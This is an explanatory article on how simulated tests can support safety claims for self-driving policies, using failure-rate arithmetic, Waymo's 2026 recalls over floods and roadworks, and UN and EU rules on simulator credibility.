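The ranking of two policies can also depend on the choice of test scenes. Suppose policy X fails in 1% of cut-ins and 5% of foggy drives, while policy Y fails in 3% of cut-ins and 2% of foggy drives. In a test with equal numbers of each, Y fails less often, at 2.5% against 3%. If cut-ins make up 80% of the scenes, X fails less often, at 1.8% against 2.8%. Developers who generate extra fog because it is scarce in their recordings therefore have to weight the results by how often fog occurs on the road, or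 they may release the wrong policy even if every generated image is perfect.

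## What simulated tests can show about safety on real roads

Weighting test results by how common each scenario is on the road is one step in a longer argument. A company that wants to show by simulation that its policy $\pi$ is safe has to estimate its failures per mile. The company's tests cover only some scenarios, $S$, so the sum of frequency times probability of failure has two parts:

$$R(\pi) = \underbrace{\sum_{s \in S} p_{\text{road}}(s)\, f_\pi(s)}_{\text{tested}} + \underbrace{\sum_{s \notin S} p_{\text{road}}(s)\, f_\pi(s)}_{\text{untested}}$$

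Simulation provides an estimate of $f_\pi$ in the first part and nothing else. To get from there to a safety claim, the company needs four premises:

1. The tests cover the relevant risks, so the untested part is small.
2. The company knows how often each tested scenario occurs on the road.
3. The simulated sensors and road users respond as real ones would, so the policy fails as often in the simulator as it would in the same situation on the road.
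4. The tested policy is the one that the company puts on the road.

If the first premise is false, the policy looks safer than it is, because including the missing scenarios could only raise the estimated risk. Errors in the other three premises can make the estimate too high or too low. "Failure" also has to mean the same thing throughout, since a total that mixes scraped bumpers with deaths is of little use.

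### A 2% failure rate in floods

Suppose a policy drives through 1,000 generated flood scenes and enters deep water in 20 of them, a failure rate of 2%. Given sampling error, the true rate for such scenes is probably between about 1.2% and 3.1%, and testing more scenes would narrow this range. But the failure rate per mile also depends on how often the cars encounter floods, which can't be learned by generating more scenes. The frequencies in this table are invented.

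| Miles per flood encountered | Miles per failure | Failures in a fleet driving 4 million miles a week |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 500,000 | 8 a week |
| 1 million | 50 million | 1 every 12 or 13 weeks |
| 100 million | 5 billion | 1 every 24 years |

The company could count floods in its fleet's recordings, but if the counting program uses the same detector as the policy, it will miss the same floods, which are the most dangerous ones. The simulated floods must also match the mix of floods on real roads. If the policy fails in 4% of deep floods and never in shallow ones, a test set with equal numbers of each will give a failure rate of 2%, but a city where most floods are deep will have a higher rate, up to 4%.

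When a test depends on another road user, the planned event may never happen. Rong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scenario Orchestration for Closed-loop Policy Evaluation of Autonomous Driving*, give the example of a left turn across oncoming traffic. If the policy approaches more slowly than the test designer expected, the scripted oncoming car has already gone past. Suppose this happens in 60 of 100 tests, and the policy crashes in two of the other 40. The failure rate is 2% across all the tests, but 5% across those that produced the situation the designer wanted to test.

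Traffic models learned from recordings react to the policy, but Rong and colleagues point out that they favour ordinary behaviour, so rare interactions seldom occur. Their own program monitors the policy during the test and changes another car's speed or route, or gives its role to a third car, so that the planned interaction still happens. In the CARLA simulator, this produced the intended cut-in in three runs out of three, while a scripted method and a learned traffic model each averaged one in three. The sample is tiny and covers only two simple, rule-based policies. Still, recording separately whether the event occurred and whether the policy failed makes it possible to calculate the failure rate from only the runs in which the event occurred. The second premise then becomes harder to meet, because a program that steers cars towards a collision creates close calls far more often than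 real drivers do.

### Why not count real miles?

A fleet on public roads encounters real floods and real drivers at their true frequencies, so it doesn't need the first three premises. The problem is the distance. In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, a US research organisation, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel without a death to show that they are no deadlier than human drivers. If deaths occur independently at a rate of $r$ per mile, the chance of none in $n$ miles is $e^{-rn}$. For 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than $r$, this chance must be at most 5%, which gives

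$$n = \frac{\ln 20}{r} = \frac{3.0}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275\ \text{million miles}$$

Here $r$ is the US death rate used in the calculation, 1.09 per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover the required distance. If one death occurs, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles. Estimating the rate to within 20% requires observing about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles of driving.

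Ten years later, the largest fleet could feasibly drive 275 million miles. Waymo reported nearly 200 million fully autonomous miles in February 2026, and at 4 million miles a week it would drive another 275 million in about 16 months. Driving those miles still can't serve as a test before release, because the public would be exposed to the policy throughout.

The driving policy also keeps changing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), on Waymo cars that drove on while a school bus's stop arm was still out, covers software from the 20 August 2025 release until the 5 November release. In those 11 weeks, even a fleet driving 4 million miles a week would have covered only 44 million miles, about a sixth of the distance. Using evidence from older versions requires an argument that the changes did not make the policy less safe.

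Simulation lets developers skip the uneventful miles. If a car encounters a flood once per million miles, 1,000 flood scenes contain as many floods as a billion miles of driving, and developers can rerun them for every new version of the driving software. Waymo reports billions of miles in virtual worlds, but mileage is a poor measure of such tests because a billion simulated miles on a dry motorway would provide almost no information about how the car handles floods.

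### Waymo's recalls in 2026

Waymo has both a large fleet and an advanced world model, so its recalls are a difficult test of this argument. The first two rows of the table come from the company's filings with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) and *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The other rows come from Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) and a Reuters report in Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

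| Recall | Vehicles | What the cars did | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flooded roads, May | 3,791 | Slowed but might not stop for deep water on faster roads | Limits on where and when the cars drive, with a final remedy to follow |
| Freeway construction zones, June | 3,871 | Drove past closure signs or between cones | New software on all cars by 29 June |
| Closed freeway lanes, November | 4,488 | Entered closed lanes 11 times in six weeks | No freeway driving until Waymo has a remedy |
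| Manual traffic control, November | Apparently the same 4,488 | Collided after losing sight of an officer directing traffic | New software, completed on 6 November |

In February, Waymo published its generated scene of a flooded cul-de-sac. On 20 April, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. According to the filing with NHTSA, the car detected water that might be too deep, slowed down and drove on. Claims Journal (2026) reports that the water swept an empty car into a creek in San Antonio, which led Waymo to suspend its service there. The company decided on a recall four days after the incident and filed it on 6 May.

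This doesn't show that the world model failed. Waymo presented the cul-de-sac as an example of what the model can generate, and a company can generate a scene without using it to test or fix its policy. The recall filing doesn't mention simulation. Even a thorough test in that scene might have missed the defect, because cars drive slowly in a cul-de-sac and the defect affected faster roads. Realistic simulated water tests whether a policy can detect a flood, but this car had detected the danger and then responded wrongly.

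Waymo's interim remedy used weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars away from likely floods. This lowered $p_{\text{road}}$ and left $f_\pi$ unchanged. The remedy is quick to apply, but it depends on knowing where the floods will be. On 20 May, two weeks after the filing, another empty car got stuck on a flooded road in Atlanta. Waymo said the roads flooded before the National Weather Service had issued any flash-flood alert, one of the signals the company relies on (Quartz, 2026). The storm also held up "a handful" of other Waymo cars, and service resumed after a week (Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026). A storm can affect many cars at once, which an average rate per mile doesn't show.

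### A repair that did not last

The construction-zone recalls show more about testing, because Waymo repaired the software and the problem came back. In April, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. According to the filing with NHTSA, the system failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. The new software improved recognition, gave construction zones higher priority and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo began returning to freeways on 25 June.

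Between 1 October and 6 November, Waymo cars entered closed lanes eight more times. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, reports that the company updated its software on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. Three days later, three cars entered lanes closed off with cones. On 11 November, California barred driverless Waymo cars from its freeways. The state called the cars an "imminent hazard", according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026).

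Before its cars returned to freeways in June, Waymo either missed the remaining weakness in testing or judged it acceptable. The published record doesn't show which, or whether Waymo used a world model in those tests. The school-bus repair raises a similar question. Claims Journal reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry in November into whether that update had failed, since most of the violations happened after Waymo installed it.

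The eight autumn events took place over 37 days. At 4 million miles a week, that is about one per 2.6 million miles. Simulation would estimate how likely a car is to fail at a closed lane, but not how often cars come to one, and the road record gives only the product of the two. If the fleet came to 800 closed lanes in that time, it failed at 1% of them, and if it came to 80,000, it failed at 0.01%. Waymo could probably estimate the number of closed lanes from maps of planned closures and its cars' routes, then use it to check its simulator. If there were 8,000, a simulated failure rate of 0.1% would predict eight events, which matches the record. A simulated rate of 0.001% would predict only 0.08 events, which would mean the simulator was far too optimistic.

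The failures also came in clusters, with five on 19 April, seven on 18 May and three on 9 November. Cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same roadworks, so seven cars failing at one site is closer to one failed test than to seven. The RAND calculation assumes independent events. When failures cluster, the same mileage is weaker evidence of safety, because a fleet can drive a long way without encountering the kind of closure that causes them.

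In its defense, Waymo says that none of the closed-lane events in the November recall caused a collision or an injury, and Rivers cites the company's claim of 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. These claims could both be true even if the cars have a systematic fault at closed lanes, because an overall crash rate is weak evidence about any one kind of situation. Recalls also can't show how useful simulation is overall, because a defect that engineers find in simulation and fix before release never leads to a recall.

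*世界模型在自动驾驶应用，为什么卡在施工道路？* (DoNews, 2026), a Chinese opinion column about world models and roadworks, also warns against treating the June recall simply as a defect of world models. It criticises the idea that training can cover every rare event. Flooding and roadworks are familiar, but a familiar scenario can combine with a new speed, traffic flow or temporary sign and cause a new failure. If that is right, the first premise can be false even when every scenario on a list has been checked off.

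### What regulators ask of simulation

US regulators don't approve driving systems before they go on sale, and recalls come after a defect appears. The UN's approach calls for evidence in advance. Its multi-pillar method, developed as the New Assessment/Test Method, combines a catalogue of scenarios with five kinds of evidence: simulation, track tests, tests on public roads, an audit of the manufacturer's safety processes, and monitoring after release. Each makes up for weaknesses in the others. Simulation can run thousands of variations of a cut-in, track tests check a few of them with a real car, and monitoring can reveal events missing from the catalogue.

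Before simulated results count, the manufacturer has to show that its virtual toolchain, meaning all the software and models behind the tests, is credible. The UN guidelines list five properties:

- capability, or what the tools can simulate and with what risks;
- accuracy, or how closely they reproduce real measurements;
- correctness, or whether the data and algorithms are sound;
- usability, or what training and experience the users need;
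- fitness for purpose, or whether the tools suit this driving system and the conditions in which it will drive.

The manufacturer also has to estimate the uncertainty in its results. A simulator might reproduce braking distances on dry roads to within half a metre and still be unfit for simulating floods. A simulator that is credible for one use therefore isn't automatically credible for another.

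EU Regulation 2022/1426, which sets rules for approving fully automated vehicles, includes a similar credibility assessment. It also suggests an overall target of $10^{-7}$ deaths per hour of operation, although manufacturers can justify a different measure. By the RAND method, showing on the road that a vehicle meets this target would take about 30 million hours without a death, or 750 million miles at 25 miles per hour. A manufacturer could hardly drive that far before launch, so it has to combine several kinds of evidence.

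On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle-standards forum adopted its first rules for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The forum adopted a UN Regulation for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals, and a global technical regulation for a different but overlapping group that includes the United States.

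The first, numbered 185, is not yet in force. It will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object, according to a notice from the United Nations (2026) dated 30 July. The global technical regulation applies in a country only once that country puts it into its own law.

Neither sets a score that a simulator must reach. In meeting records collected in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a co-chair of the drafting group explains that the rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough) and reporting after release than on fixed tests with pass marks. The draft guidance described in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) covers both the credibility of simulation and tests to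 confirm the manufacturer's results.

In a related effort to allow virtual testing more widely in vehicle regulation, France listed uncertainties, safety margins, credibility levels and auditors' skills among the matters that still need agreement after a workshop in May, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Introduction of Virtual Testing* (2026). With a safety margin, for example, a car that must stop one metre before a pedestrian on a track might have to stop two metres before one in simulation, and setting that margin requires knowing how large the simulator's errors can be.

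### Can a learned simulator qualify?

Developers have good reasons to include learned simulators in safety tests. Nobody can stage thousands of floods or wrong-way lorries on public roads, and for most rare events, hand-built simulators also lack real recordings to check against. A developer can store a fixed version of the model and its random seeds so that an auditor can repeat a test. In systems such as AlpaSim, ordinary software tracks the cars' positions and the learned model supplies only the images, which leaves the developer less to validate.

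A simulator can also be useful without being very accurate. If a policy drives into generated floodwater, engineers can flood part of a test track and check whether the real car does the same. If it does, the failure is real, however poor the simulator. It is much harder to confirm a pass in simulation. The car would have to complete 149 track runs in a row without a failure to show with 95% confidence that its true failure rate is no higher than 2%, and that result would hold only for the depths and speeds tested.

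An engineer can inspect the braking equation in a hand-built simulator, but a learned model has billions of weights and no separate equation for braking. Engineers therefore have to check it against real data, which is scarcest for the rare events the model is supposed to generate. A learned simulator may be accurate at water depths of 10 and 40 centimetres but wrong at 25, and retraining it to fix this may change its results elsewhere. Its errors can also make a driving policy look safer than it is, as happened when models trained on data without crashes left out collisions.

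The second difficulty is that tests are often not independent. The manufacturer usually builds the policy, trains the simulator and selects the scenarios, so a blind spot in the company's data can affect all three. An auditor can reduce this risk by keeping some scenarios secret and repeating a sample on a track. The FIA, an international federation of motoring organisations, supports the UN rules. But in FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), its advocacy director, Stefano Ammirati, describes them as a beginning, not as definitive validation of the technology.

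Waymo already has the evidence it needs to test a learned simulator on roadworks, because it knows which software its cars were running in May and which closures they entered. It could rebuild those closures, vary the positions of the cones and the surrounding traffic, and run the old software through them, along with closures that the cars had handled correctly. If the simulator is accurate, the old software should fail about as often as it did on the road. If the old software passes nearly every time, the simulator can't detect this fault, and a pass for the repaired software would be very little evidence that the repair works.
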